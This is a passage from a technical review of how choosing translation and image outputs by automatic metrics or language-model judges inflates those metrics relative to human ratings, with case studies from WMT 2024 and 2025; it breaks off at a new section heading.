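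A shortage of data can't explain significant losses, but chance may explain some of them, because the study made many comparisons. If ten methods were no better or worse than greedy decoding in any of six pairs, about 1.5 of the 60 comparisons would still be significantly worse at the usual 5% level. One bad result for one metric in one pair would therefore mean little, and the change in the kinds of error is the more important finding.

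Selected translations had fewer fluency errors than greedy ones but more accuracy errors. In a typical case, the Chinese seller had "not yet" shipped an item, but the selected translation described the seller as out of stock. Selection had replaced an awkward but accurate sentence with a fluent, false one. This is worse for most users, because they can notice an awkward phrase and allow for it, but can't tell from a fluent sentence that the meaning has changed.

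One would also expect this pattern from a metric that, like COMET in the tests with numbers, is more sensitive to wording than to a changed detail. A set of 128 candidates will often include one that reads slightly more smoothly than the greedy translation but contains an error of detail that barely affects its score.

### Averaging ranks instead of trusting one score

Kovacs and colleagues then combined several metrics, and raters found the translations this ensemble selected significantly better than those from greedy decoding (p < 0.001). The same generator had produced both, and the ensemble selected from the same pool as the single metrics. The pool therefore already contained better translations, which the single metrics had failed to select reliably.

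The ensemble ranks all the candidates for a sentence under each metric, either by QE score or by average score in MBR decoding, and keeps the candidate with the best average rank. The table shows this for the four translations of the German sentence about the shop, with ranks in brackets. The scores under metric 1 are the QE scores from the original example, and those under the other two metrics are invented. Metric 3 predicts a penalty, so its lowest value is the best.

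| Candidate | Metric 1 (0 to 1) | Metric 2 (0 to 100) | Metric 3 (penalty) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: doesn't open until ten | 0.86 (2) | 90 (2) | 0.8 (1) | **1.67** |
| B: only opens at ten | 0.84 (3) | 93 (1) | 1.1 (2) | 2.00 |
| C: opens only at ten | 0.79 (4) | 85 (3) | 2.0 (3) | 3.33 |
| D: is open until ten | 0.88 (1) | 62 (4) | 5.5 (4) | 3.00 |

Selecting by metric 1 alone would return the mistranslation D. Averaging the ranks puts A first, because the other two metrics rank D last. Averaging ranks also avoids converting between the three metrics' scales, which was a difficulty with the reward-model ensembles that combine scores directly.

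Using ranks also limits how much one metric can help a candidate, because even a metric that greatly overrates a translation can only rank it first. In a pool of 128, a candidate that two metrics rank first and a third ranks last has an average rank of about 43, so it loses to a candidate that all three rank fortieth. A single metric can therefore keep a candidate from being selected by ranking it near the bottom. This protects less against subtle errors. If the third metric penalizes the error but lowers the candidate only to twentieth place, the average rank is about 7, and the candidate may well win.

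One drawback is that the method treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from 64th to 65th, so it ignores the size of the differences between a metric's scores. When all the candidates are nearly equal, tiny and probably meaningless score differences still spread them over 128 ranks. The method also doesn't make selection any less likely to favor an error that no metric in the ensemble detects.

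Full MBR decoding also takes a lot of computation, and each added metric increases it. Kovacs and colleagues therefore also built two-step ensembles, in which QE metrics discard most of the candidates before MBR decoding chooses among the rest. For 128 candidates, full MBR decoding with one metric requires 16,256 comparisons. If the first step keeps 32 candidates, 128 QE scores and 992 comparisons are enough. The ratings collected by Fernandes and colleagues suggest that filtering candidates first need not lower quality. Their two-stage method was the best of the four for English–Russian and English–French, while tuned reranking alone was best for the two English–German systems.

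### Why the later ratings are less favourable

The studies from 2021 to 2023 look more favorable to selection than the 2024 study, but their results conflict only for MBR decoding with a single learned metric. That method beat beam search in most of the early comparisons but did not reliably beat greedy decoding from Gemini. Reranking with a single QE metric had already failed in both early studies that tested it, and combining several metrics helped in both 2022 and 2024.

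Kovacs and colleagues' main explanation is that the baseline has become fluent. Older translation systems often produced clumsy sentences, so selecting outputs with a metric that gives higher scores to fluent text could improve them a great deal. Modern language models leave little room to improve fluency, so the gain no longer offsets the loss of accuracy.

This could reverse the result without any change in the metric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selection always halves the fluency penalty and raises the accuracy penalty by 10%. If an older system has 2 penalty points for each, its total falls from 4 to 3.2, and raters see a clear improvement. If a modern system has 0.3 points for fluency and 2 for accuracy, its total rises from 2.3 to 2.35, and raters see a slight decline.

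The early data partly support this account, since gains were smaller or absent where beam search was already good, as for German–English in 2021 and the large English–German system in 2022. English–French is an exception, because raters preferred the selected translations even though the baseline was close to the human translation.

However, the error counts show that selection improved accuracy as well as fluency in some systems. In 2021, mistranslations and omissions fell along with awkward phrases. In 2022, tuned reranking and the two-stage method roughly halved the number of wrongly chosen words for English–Russian, with almost no increase in other errors.

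A broader version of the explanation fits both periods better. Older systems made many easily detected accuracy errors, such as a missing clause or a word from the wrong subject, so selecting by a metric could remove these as well as clumsy phrasing. The accuracy errors in a modern system's output are probably subtler, and a pool of 128 samples contains new ones that the greedy translation avoided. Selection would then remove few errors and could introduce many that the metric can't detect. Nobody has tested this directly, which would require using the same metric to choose from the pools of an old and a new system and having the same raters mark both.

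The studies also differ in their metrics, language pairs and baselines, any of which could account for part of the difference in results. The early MBR results with BLEURT are for German, English and Chinese, while Kovacs and colleagues also used other metrics and a different set of language pairs. The early baselines used beam search, and the later one used greedy decoding.

The 2024 study used only one generator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, so its result may not hold for that model's successors or for other models. It also used only one pool size, 128 candidates. A single metric that does harm at that size might help with eight candidates, as the blind-spot model predicts, but the study didn't test smaller pools. Only one person rated each translation, so if a rater misread the source, nobody corrected the mistake.

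### A positive result against a random sample

At first sight, the most extensive newer ratings of QE reranking support selection. Tan and colleagues used five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, to translate from English into Japanese, and selected the candidate that CometKiwi scored highest out of 1,024. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments for each model size under the ESA protocol, where 100 is the best score.

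| Generator size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human translation scored 73.5, slightly below the selected output of the largest model. With selection, each model also scored higher than the next larger model did without selection. Selection with CometKiwi alone worked much better here than selection with COMET-QE alone did in the early studies, perhaps partly because CometKiwi is a newer metric.

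The baseline is probably another part of the explanation, because a random sample is easier to beat than greedy decoding. Tan and colleagues sampled at full temperature, excluding only the least probable tokens, which together make up 5% of the probability. This probably hurts small models' output most. The downward trend in the last column therefore fits the idea that better generators gain less, but it would also appear if larger models lost less through random sampling.

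For the largest models, the sample of segments is also small. If the difference between a segment's two ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the mean difference over 50 segments is 2.8 points. The gain of 22.8 would then be far larger than chance could plausibly explain, but the gain of 5.2 would be less than two standard errors. The evidence is therefore weakest for the models most like those people now use for translation.

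The annotators rated translations only from pools of 1 and 1,024 candidates, so their ratings don't show how quality changed between those sizes. Quality may have risen all the way, or it may have peaked at 30 candidates and then declined to a level still well above one random sample. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 69.8 with 1,024 attempts, while the 72-billion-parameter model reached 69.4 with a single attempt and roughly one two-hundredth of the computation for generating text. With a pool of eight or 16, the smaller model might have done almost as well as it did with 1,024, using far less computation.

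The Japanese ratings show that CometKiwi can distinguish good samples from bad ones in a mixed pool, which is consistent with what Kovacs and colleagues found when comparing against greedy decoding. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) reports better human ratings after using CometKiwi scores as a training signal, but training changes the generator, so this result doesn't settle the effect of selection alone either.

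Other recent work lacks human ratings where they would be especially useful. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) applies selection to longer texts, where QE metrics tend to favour some lengths over others, and lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation on its conclusions about overfitting. Tan and colleagues also selected translations from English into Icelandic, a language that most sizes of Qwen2.5 handle badly. As the pool grew, the neural metrics kept rising, while BLEU and chrF fell sharply for every model but the largest. Many of the selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. The four annotators rated only the Japanese translations, so the extent of the harm to the Icelandic ones is unknown.

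## Judging one metric's choices by other metrics

Because human ratings are expensive, researchers often select outputs with one metric and evaluate them with others. Tan and colleagues, for example, selected translations with CometKiwi and then scored them with BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and Remedy, giving each of these metrics reference translations as well. If scores that weren't used for selection also rise, that may mean the outputs are better, or that the metrics make the same errors as the one used to select them.

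### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, study what they call metric interference, in which the metric that evaluates an output, or a related metric, also helped to produce it. They write an ordinary evaluation as

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r),

where x is the source, h(x) the system's translation, r the reference, M the metric and q̂ its score. If a metric M′ influenced the translation, this becomes

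q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r).

When metric M chooses the outputs and metric M′ scores them, the score is unreliable if M′ is the same metric as M, or if the two agree more often than their shared agreement with human judgement would explain.

Interference is direct when a metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in best-of-N selection and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric M affects the generator's weights θ, for example when it is used to select training data. The estimated quality is then q̂ = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r). Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to do more damage, and tested both kinds.

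### Which metrics rise after selection

In the experiment on direct interference, Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, produced 20 candidates for each segment of a 2023 test set. MBR decoding then chose among them using one of four metrics. The table shows the English–Chinese results for three of these metrics. "COMET" refers to the 2022 version, and lower MetricX scores are better.

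| Evaluating metric | Greedy decoding | Selected with COMET | Selected with BLEURT | Selected with chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 | **43.45** |
| BLEU | **44.46** | 40.21 | 39.14 | 43.97 |
| COMET | 87.22 | **88.38** | 87.06 | 87.15 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | **74.33** | 72.78 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | **81.95** | 81.65 | 81.16 |
| xCOMET, with reference | 87.27 | **87.95** | 87.61 | 86.76 |
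| MetricX, with reference | 1.40 | 1.30 | **1.29** | 1.42 |

Translations selected with COMET, BLEURT or chrF scored best on the metric used to select them. Selecting with COMET also improved scores on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, but worsened them on chrF, BLEU and BLEURT. In the other three language pairs (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English), selecting with COMET or BLEURT improved scores on all the neural metrics and worsened them on chrF and BLEU. Results were much the same with larger pools of 50 candidates and a Tower model with 70 billion parameters.

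The size of the rise is also suspicious. With greedy decoding, the larger Tower model, ten times the size of the small one, scored only 0.10 COMET points higher, whereas using COMET to select from 20 candidates added 1.16 points. Pombal and colleagues cite a conversion by which people would normally prefer the higher-scoring of two systems 1.16 points apart more than 90% of the time. They consider this figure too high for translations selected this way.

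They then compared the scores segment by segment. When the large model replaced the small one, with no metric involved in choosing outputs, chrF and COMET changed in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When COMET chose the small model's outputs instead, the two metrics agreed for about 63%. COMET rose while chrF fell in about another 33%, and these segments caused the disagreement in the averages. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

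Selection with BLEURT also raised COMET's scores relative to chrF, though less strongly. This is easy to miss in the table because COMET's average fell slightly. But chrF fell by more than four points, which would ordinarily go with a larger drop in COMET.

None of this proves that COMET was wrong, since chrF gives low scores to correct paraphrases and MBR decoding may have chosen more of them. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that overlap metrics may be biased against selected translations, so they also used human scores from a 2024 competition. They compared English–Chinese translations from GPT-4 with those from the large Tower model, which were chosen by MBR decoding with COMET. For the same lead over other systems in human score, Tower had a larger lead in COMET than GPT-4 did. This is better evidence that selection inflates scores on the metric used to select, although COMET might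 have overrated Tower's translations somewhat even without selection.

Checking with a metric that correlates weakly with the selecting metric does not necessarily avoid the problem. On the same English–Chinese test set, COMET correlated less with CometKiwi (0.56) than with chrF (0.67), yet selection with COMET raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores. COMET and chrF probably correlate on ordinary output because both use the reference, but selection favours the candidates on which they disagree.

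### Language models as judges

Pombal and colleagues repeated the experiment for Chinese–English with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, two language models that other researchers had trained to evaluate text. Higher scores are better in every column, including the one with negative values.

| Selected with | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | **49.80** |
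| Prometheus 2 | **4.06** | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | **−4.86** | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | **82.32** | 48.87 |

Selecting outputs with either language-model judge raised the scores from both judges but lowered two translation metrics, chrF and COMET. Checking one judge's choices with the other would therefore have shown only an improvement.

When metrics disagree about a program, tests can show which is right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge its own programs. With one candidate per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of programs, and 27% passed the tests. When the judge chose among 16, it accepted about 88% of the chosen programs, but only 29% passed.

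Other judges would have caught only some of these errors. In a separate check without selection, Zhou gave wrong programs written by the same model to three judges: the model itself, a larger Qwen3 model and Google's Gemma 3. All three accepted the same 16% of these programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

A judge closely related to the generator can also be biased, even if it wasn't used to select the outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and unrelated judges, and found a similar bias in most related pairs of judge and generator. One cause, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong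 answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. So a judge from the generator's family is a poor choice for checking selected outputs.

### Filtering training data

To test indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million. They selected the translations either at random or by taking those that one metric (CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX) rated best. The three metrics' selections barely overlapped. For English–Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. In the other three language pairs, xCOMET gave a better score to the model trained on CometKiwi's selection than to the one trained on xCOMET's.

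Filtering with CometKiwi improved all nine evaluation scores over random sampling in all four language pairs. For English–Chinese, chrF rose from 24.36 to 26.57 and COMET from 76.78 to 79.28. A shared bias is a less likely explanation when both neural and overlap metrics improve, but the experiment included no human ratings to confirm the gain.

For English–German, evaluating the model only with xCOMET would have hidden large drops in other metrics. Filtering with xCOMET raised the reference-based xCOMET score from 62.3 to 64.9 but lowered chrF from 50.8 to 39.6, COMET from 69.3 to 65.5 and CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2.

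### Correcting the selecting metric

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust. It replaces the selecting metric's score with the score that the other metrics would lead one to expect. In their main experiment, where COMET was the selecting metric, it worked as follows:

1. Take translations that COMET did not choose, such as the same model's greedy output.
2. Score each one with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
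3. For each language pair, train a random forest (an average of many small decision trees) to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Score the translations under evaluation with the four other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score instead of the real one.

Suppose greedy translations with certain scores on the four other metrics usually get 0.84 from COMET. If a selected translation has the same four scores but COMET gives it 0.90, MintAdjust gives it about 0.84. The method needs no human ratings because it only learns how the metrics normally relate.

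The researchers tested it on 11 language pairs from the 2024 competition, where Tower with COMET-based MBR decoding came first on automatic metrics but not in the human ranking. They compared Tower with each other system and measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is higher when the metric's scores and the human ratings give similar statistical confidence about which system is better. If a significance test gives a p-value of 0.02 using the human ratings and 0.10 using the metric's scores, the soft pairwise accuracy for that comparison is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

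| Evaluation score | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | **0.8278** | **0.6846** |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Across all systems, the correction made a negligible difference. It did better than COMET in seven language pairs, the same in two and worse in two, but a large loss for English–Ukrainian (from 0.81 to 0.72) cancelled most of the gains. Among strong systems, the improvement was clearer but still small, and it is based on at most three comparisons per language pair, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

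The table gives at least as much reason to doubt the usual practice of switching to another metric. No single alternative was more accurate than COMET, even though COMET had chosen Tower's translations. One likely reason is that most of the other systems were clearly better or worse than Tower, so moderately inflating Tower's score rarely changed the order. Where the systems were close in quality, all the scores were much less accurate.

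The choice of predictors mattered more than the basic correction did. With only reference-based metrics as predictors, MintAdjust reached 0.8512, and 0.8656 when it also learned from the outputs of all the other systems. With only QE metrics it reached 0.8199, worse than uncorrected COMET. Pombal and colleagues tried several combinations on the same human ratings, so the best figure is probably somewhat too high. Still, the gap between the two kinds of predictor suggests that the correction may not help when no references are available.

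MintAdjust can't correct for an error that all the metrics miss, such as a wrong year. It can also remove a real gain, because it treats any improvement that only COMET detects as inflation.

### Images chosen by one scorer

The same questions arise for images, where scorers differ more obviously in what they measure. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, and different noise gives a different image for the same prompt. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, applied best-of-N selection to this noise. They used the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 200 prompts, with enough computation for 96 candidates per prompt.

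The study selected images with each of three scorers. The Aesthetic Score predicts how people rate an image's visual quality, without considering the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts general human preferences. A fourth scorer combined these three by average rank, as the translation ensemble of Kovacs and colleagues did. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used for selection, then graded the images from 0 to 100.

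| Selected with | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | **6.38** | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | **0.82** | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | **1.58** | 87.09 |
| Average rank of all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | **88.18** |

Selecting images by Aesthetic Score slightly lowered their CLIPScore, and vice versa, but Gemini's grade rose every time. An image can become prettier while matching its prompt less well, so the disagreement between the two scores doesn't mean that either scorer was wrong.

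The combined scorer came second on each individual score and first on Gemini's grade. Only Gemini's grade is a separate check, because the combined scorer includes the other three scores. The same caution applies to *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), which reports that an ensemble of eight image scorers had the best average rank across metrics. However, selecting with any of the scorers in that experiment improved on the baseline across metrics, so selecting for one score does not always lower the others. Gemini is also a learned judge, and neither result includes human ratings.

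Adding a scorer helps only if it measures something the task requires. On a second set of prompts, which tests whether images show the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects, ImageReward alone beat the combined scorers in all six categories. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the Aesthetic Score. Selecting with that score alone lowered the texture result from 0.63 to 0.58.

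A simpler experiment in the same paper showed a failure that no score for a single image can detect. The search chose images by how confidently a classifier recognised the requested object. As the search grew, individual images kept improving, but the collection became less varied, and a standard measure of the whole collection then got worse.

### What agreement and disagreement can prove

Disagreement between metrics can prove, without any human ratings, that at least one of them is wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two experts who give different answers can't both be right, though two who agree could still both be wrong.

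When two metrics choose opposite winners, at least one is wrong. If this happens on a fraction d of segments, their error rates add up to at least d, and the worse metric has an error rate of at least d/2. In the Tower experiment, COMET and chrF moved in opposite directions on about 33% of segments. If one translation in each of those pairs was really better, at least one of the metrics was wrong on 16% or more of all segments. This lower bound doesn't identify which metric was wrong that often, and it doesn't limit how often both were wrong on the same segment.

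Agreement is weaker evidence than the number of metrics suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judged which of two answers was better. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten open-weight judges, ρ was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors of frontier judges correlated about as strongly between companies as within one company, so buying judges from different providers doesn't guarantee independent checks.

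Translation metrics from different developers can also share errors. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system should have translated an English sentence into Chinese. xCOMET scored a Korean translation 97.9 out of 100, and MetricX gave it a penalty of only 2.4 out of 25. For a Chinese translation with an invented addition, MetricX gave an even lower penalty of 2.1, but xCOMET gave a score of only 81. Comparing the two metrics would have flagged the invented addition but missed the wrong language.

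We can't calculate the correlation between errors from the scores alone, because we need to know which judgements were errors. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend a small set of examples with trusted labels. For selected translations, this set should include both segments on which the metrics agree and segments on which they disagree. Kovacs and colleagues found translations that other neural metrics scored above greedy output but raters scored below it. A check limited to disagreements between neural metrics could have missed them.

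## Translation competitions scored by metrics and then by people

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which research groups and companies translate the same new texts. In 2024 and 2025 the organisers ranked the entries with automatic metrics, then asked people to rate the translations. Many entrants use a metric to train their system or to select its outputs. If such an entry ranks much higher on the metrics than in the human ratings, metric interference is a likely reason.

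### Tower in 2024

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report on 28 participants and 11 language pairs. The metrics put Unbabel's Tower, with 70 billion parameters, first in every pair. With human raters it won eight pairs, more than any other participant, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the organisers had added for comparison, won nine. (Systems that the ratings can't separate share a win, so the wins add up to more than 11.)

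The organisers think Tower's lead in the automatic ranking was inflated because they ranked systems partly with COMET, the metric Tower used for MBR decoding. This is direct interference, which arises when the system selects its output.

Losing the lead in three of 11 pairs is weak evidence by itself, because the winner's curse made some fall likely even for a system that had never used COMET. The comparison with GPT-4 by Pombal and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it showed that Tower's lead in COMET was larger than its lead in human score would justify. Tower was still one of the best systems in the competition.

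### The combined score of 2025

In 2025 the organisers used a broader automatic score, AutoRank. For most language pairs it gives equal weight to five metrics. Three are the trained metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi; the first two also use a human reference. The other two are scores from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which rate each translation without a reference, using a prompt called GEMBA. The prompt names the target language so that fluent text in the wrong language doesn't get a high score.

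To put the metrics on a common scale, the organisers computed for each system and each metric

z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile),

where x is the system's average score on that metric, and the median, the best score and the 25th percentile are taken over all systems. They averaged z over the metrics and stretched the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. An AutoRank of 4.0 therefore doesn't mean fourth place. It shows how far a system is behind the leader.

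AutoRank's denominator keeps one very poor system from changing a metric's weight. Suppose five systems score 90, 88, 86, 84 and 20 on one metric and 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82 on another. If the organisers divided by the full range, the two-point gap between the top two systems would count as 0.03 on the first metric and 0.25 on the second. AutoRank's denominator is 6 for both metrics, so the gap counts as 0.33 on each.

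This protects against outliers but not against a bias that several metrics share. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published before the human results, warned that the ranking might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding. The organisers had included language-model judges partly to reduce this bias. But Kocmi and colleagues' final report on the 2025 competition notes that some entrants had used GEMBA itself as a reward in training, so this protection worked only against entrants who had optimised for something else.

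### Shy-hunyuan-MT in 2025

Shy-hunyuan-MT (Shy) is a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model. It led AutoRank in all of the 16 language pairs that people rated except English–Bhojpuri. Its human ratings were much more mixed. The table shows seven of the pairs where its AutoRank was 1.0. Places count only machine systems that people rated, usually 18 per pair, and scores run from 0 to 100 under the ESA protocol.

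| Language pair | Next-best AutoRank | Shy's place with people | Shy's human score | Best machine system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 4.0 | 2nd | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Russian | 4.2 | 2nd | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 3.3 | 4th | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.8 | 4th | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Czech–German | 2.1 | 5th | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English–Japanese | 2.3 | 7th | 79.9 | 85.8 |
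| English–Arabic (Egyptian) | 2.5 | 12th | 3.2 | 77.0 |

In the 15 language pairs where Shy ranked first on automatic metrics, its median rank in human evaluation was fourth. People ranked it first among the machine systems only in English–Korean, although in English–Italian its difference from the leaders was not significant. Among open systems with fewer than 20 billion parameters, it ranked first in ten pairs. Shy was therefore very good for a small system, but in most of these pairs it was not the best overall, despite its metric scores.

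A lead in 15 language pairs can't be luck, and the size of the lead is also suspicious. For English–Chinese, the nine systems behind Shy had AutoRanks between 4.0 and 5.7, so Shy led the runner-up by more than the runner-up led the tenth system. People scored Shy at 88.2, near the top of the group but not first, and the other nine between 79.0 and 88.4.

The Arabic result is a different kind of failure. Systems were supposed to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but many often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Raters had instructions to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language, which probably explains scores as low as 3.2. The raters for this language pair agreed almost perfectly on the texts they all rated (a correlation of 0.96), so the low scores aren't noise. AutoRank evidently gave the dialect far too little weight, even though two of its metrics used a human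 reference and two used a prompt that named the target language.

Human rankings are less reliable for some other pairs. The correlation between raters was only 0.28 for English–Japanese and 0.23 for English–Chinese, so a difference of one or two places in those rankings means little. For English–Serbian, a translation researcher re-rated 40 documents. The official raters had scored GPT-4.1 well above Shy on these documents (93.8 to 86.4), but the researcher scored Shy higher (85.8 to 82.8). The general pattern over 15 pairs is much better evidence than Shy's exact rank in any one pair.

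### Training on metrics is not selection

Shy is weak evidence that selecting outputs by a metric backfires. Kocmi and colleagues mention it in their conclusion as a sign of "persistent metric bias in MBR", but their overview of the entries lists neither MBR decoding nor QE reranking for Shy. Where they discuss its fall in detail, they suspect its training.

Shy's developers trained the system with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each translation's score with the average for a group of translations of the same text. The scores came from a large version of xCOMET and from GEMBA with the language model DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank contains a smaller version of xCOMET and two GEMBA judges, so three of its five parts are closely related to the scores Shy was trained to raise.

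This fits the lead well, except for English–Maasai, where the organisers didn't trust the learned metrics and computed AutoRank from chrF++ alone. Shy led there too, although chrF++ is not one of its reported training scores. Human judges placed it fifth among machine systems. This pair is weak evidence, because even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100.

Shy's fall is therefore better evidence about training against a metric than about choosing from a fixed pool. The ranking also can't show whether this training made Shy's translations worse, because nobody entered a version trained without xCOMET or GEMBA. Such a version might have placed lower with people as well.

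### Entries that selected their outputs

Eleven teams in 2025 reported using MBR decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation separately. If selection alone made metrics overrate a system, these teams' entries should usually place lower in the human ranking than in AutoRank. The next table compares the two rankings of the 18 rated machine systems for two language pairs, with tied systems sharing the better place. The organisers collected the Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 translations themselves, using a sampling temperature of zero and no metric to select outputs.

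| System | Selection at output time | English–Japanese: AutoRank → people | Japanese–Chinese: AutoRank → people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy | none listed | 1st → 7th | 1st → 4th |
| In2x | MBR | 2nd → 12th | 2nd → 10th |
| Kaze-MT | QE | not rated | 4th → 9th |
| Wenyiil | MBR and QE | 5th → 4th | 6th → 6th |
| Algharb | MBR with a trained reranker | 7th → 2nd | 5th → 2nd |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 8th → 6th | 8th → 7th |
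| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 3rd → 1st | 3rd → 1st |
| Claude 4 | none | 12th → 8th | 10th → 3rd |

Of the entries that fell, Kaze-MT is the most useful because it used Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters without further training. Training on a metric therefore can't explain its fall from fourth to ninth, and selection by quality estimation is a plausible cause. But nobody entered the same model without selection, so Kaze-MT may still have been better than plain Qwen2.5, though by less than AutoRank suggested.

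In2x, which adapted the same base model and used MBR decoding, fell further in both pairs. Algharb rose, although it combined MBR decoding with GRPO training. Human evaluators ranked it first in English–Chinese, where three systems had better AutoRanks, and joint first in English–Ukrainian. A system can rely heavily on metrics and still produce excellent translations, perhaps because its base model and training data matter more than how it picks the final output.

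Across all the rated systems, results differed between the two language pairs. For Japanese–Chinese, five of the eight entries that reported MBR decoding or quality estimation ranked lower with people than with AutoRank, as did only one of the other ten, Shy. For English–Japanese, only two of the eight fell and five rose. Small rises are weak evidence, because one system's fall lifts others. But if selection always inflated AutoRank by a large amount, we would expect these entries to fall consistently in both pairs, and they did not.

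The competition's results can't separate these causes because the entries differ in base model, model size, training data, prompts, editing after translation and use of metrics. The two rankings also cover different texts. AutoRank averages over the whole test set, whereas people rated only the half on which the systems' translations differed most. A system that does unusually well on easy texts could therefore place lower in the human ranking than in AutoRank, even if every metric were accurate.

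### The same model with and without adaptation

Comparing two entries based on the same model removes some of these differences. The organisers collected translations from Command A, a general language model with 111 billion parameters, and its developer, Cohere, entered an adapted version called CommandA-WMT. Cohere trained the adapted version on pairs of better and worse translations, had it reason step by step, and chose among 20 candidates by MBR decoding with MetricX. People rated both versions in eight language pairs. The table leaves out English–Maasai, where both scored below 2.

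| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, adapted | Human score, original | Human score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | **3.6** | 76.4 | **82.6** |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | **1.3** | 86.4 | **88.7** |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | **3.9** | 84.0 | **86.3** |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | **2.6** | 73.2 | **75.5** |
| English–Korean (MQM, 0 is perfect) | 6.0 | **2.9** | −4.7 | **−4.3** |
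| Czech–German | 4.8 | **2.1** | **86.8** | 85.6 |
| English–Arabic (Egyptian) | 8.6 | **4.1** | **74.0** | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved substantially in every row. People ranked the adapted version clearly higher in the first three rows and clearly lower in the last two, based on the rank ranges that the organisers derived from significance tests. The differences for Italian and Korean were too small to be conclusive.

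A developer relying only on AutoRank would have released the adapted version for all seven pairs. That would have been right or harmless for five of them, a slight mistake for German and a serious one for Egyptian Arabic, where the human score fell by more than half. Italian had the largest improvement in AutoRank but no conclusive improvement in the human scores, so the size of the automatic gain didn't reliably predict the human result either.

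Some of the improvement in the automatic score was to be expected because AutoRank includes MetricX, the metric that chose the adapted version's outputs. But the compared versions differ in training, reasoning and selection, and any of these could have caused the German decline. To isolate the effect of selection, Cohere would have had to submit the adapted model's outputs both with and without MBR decoding for raters to score.

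### The metrics also decided whom people rated

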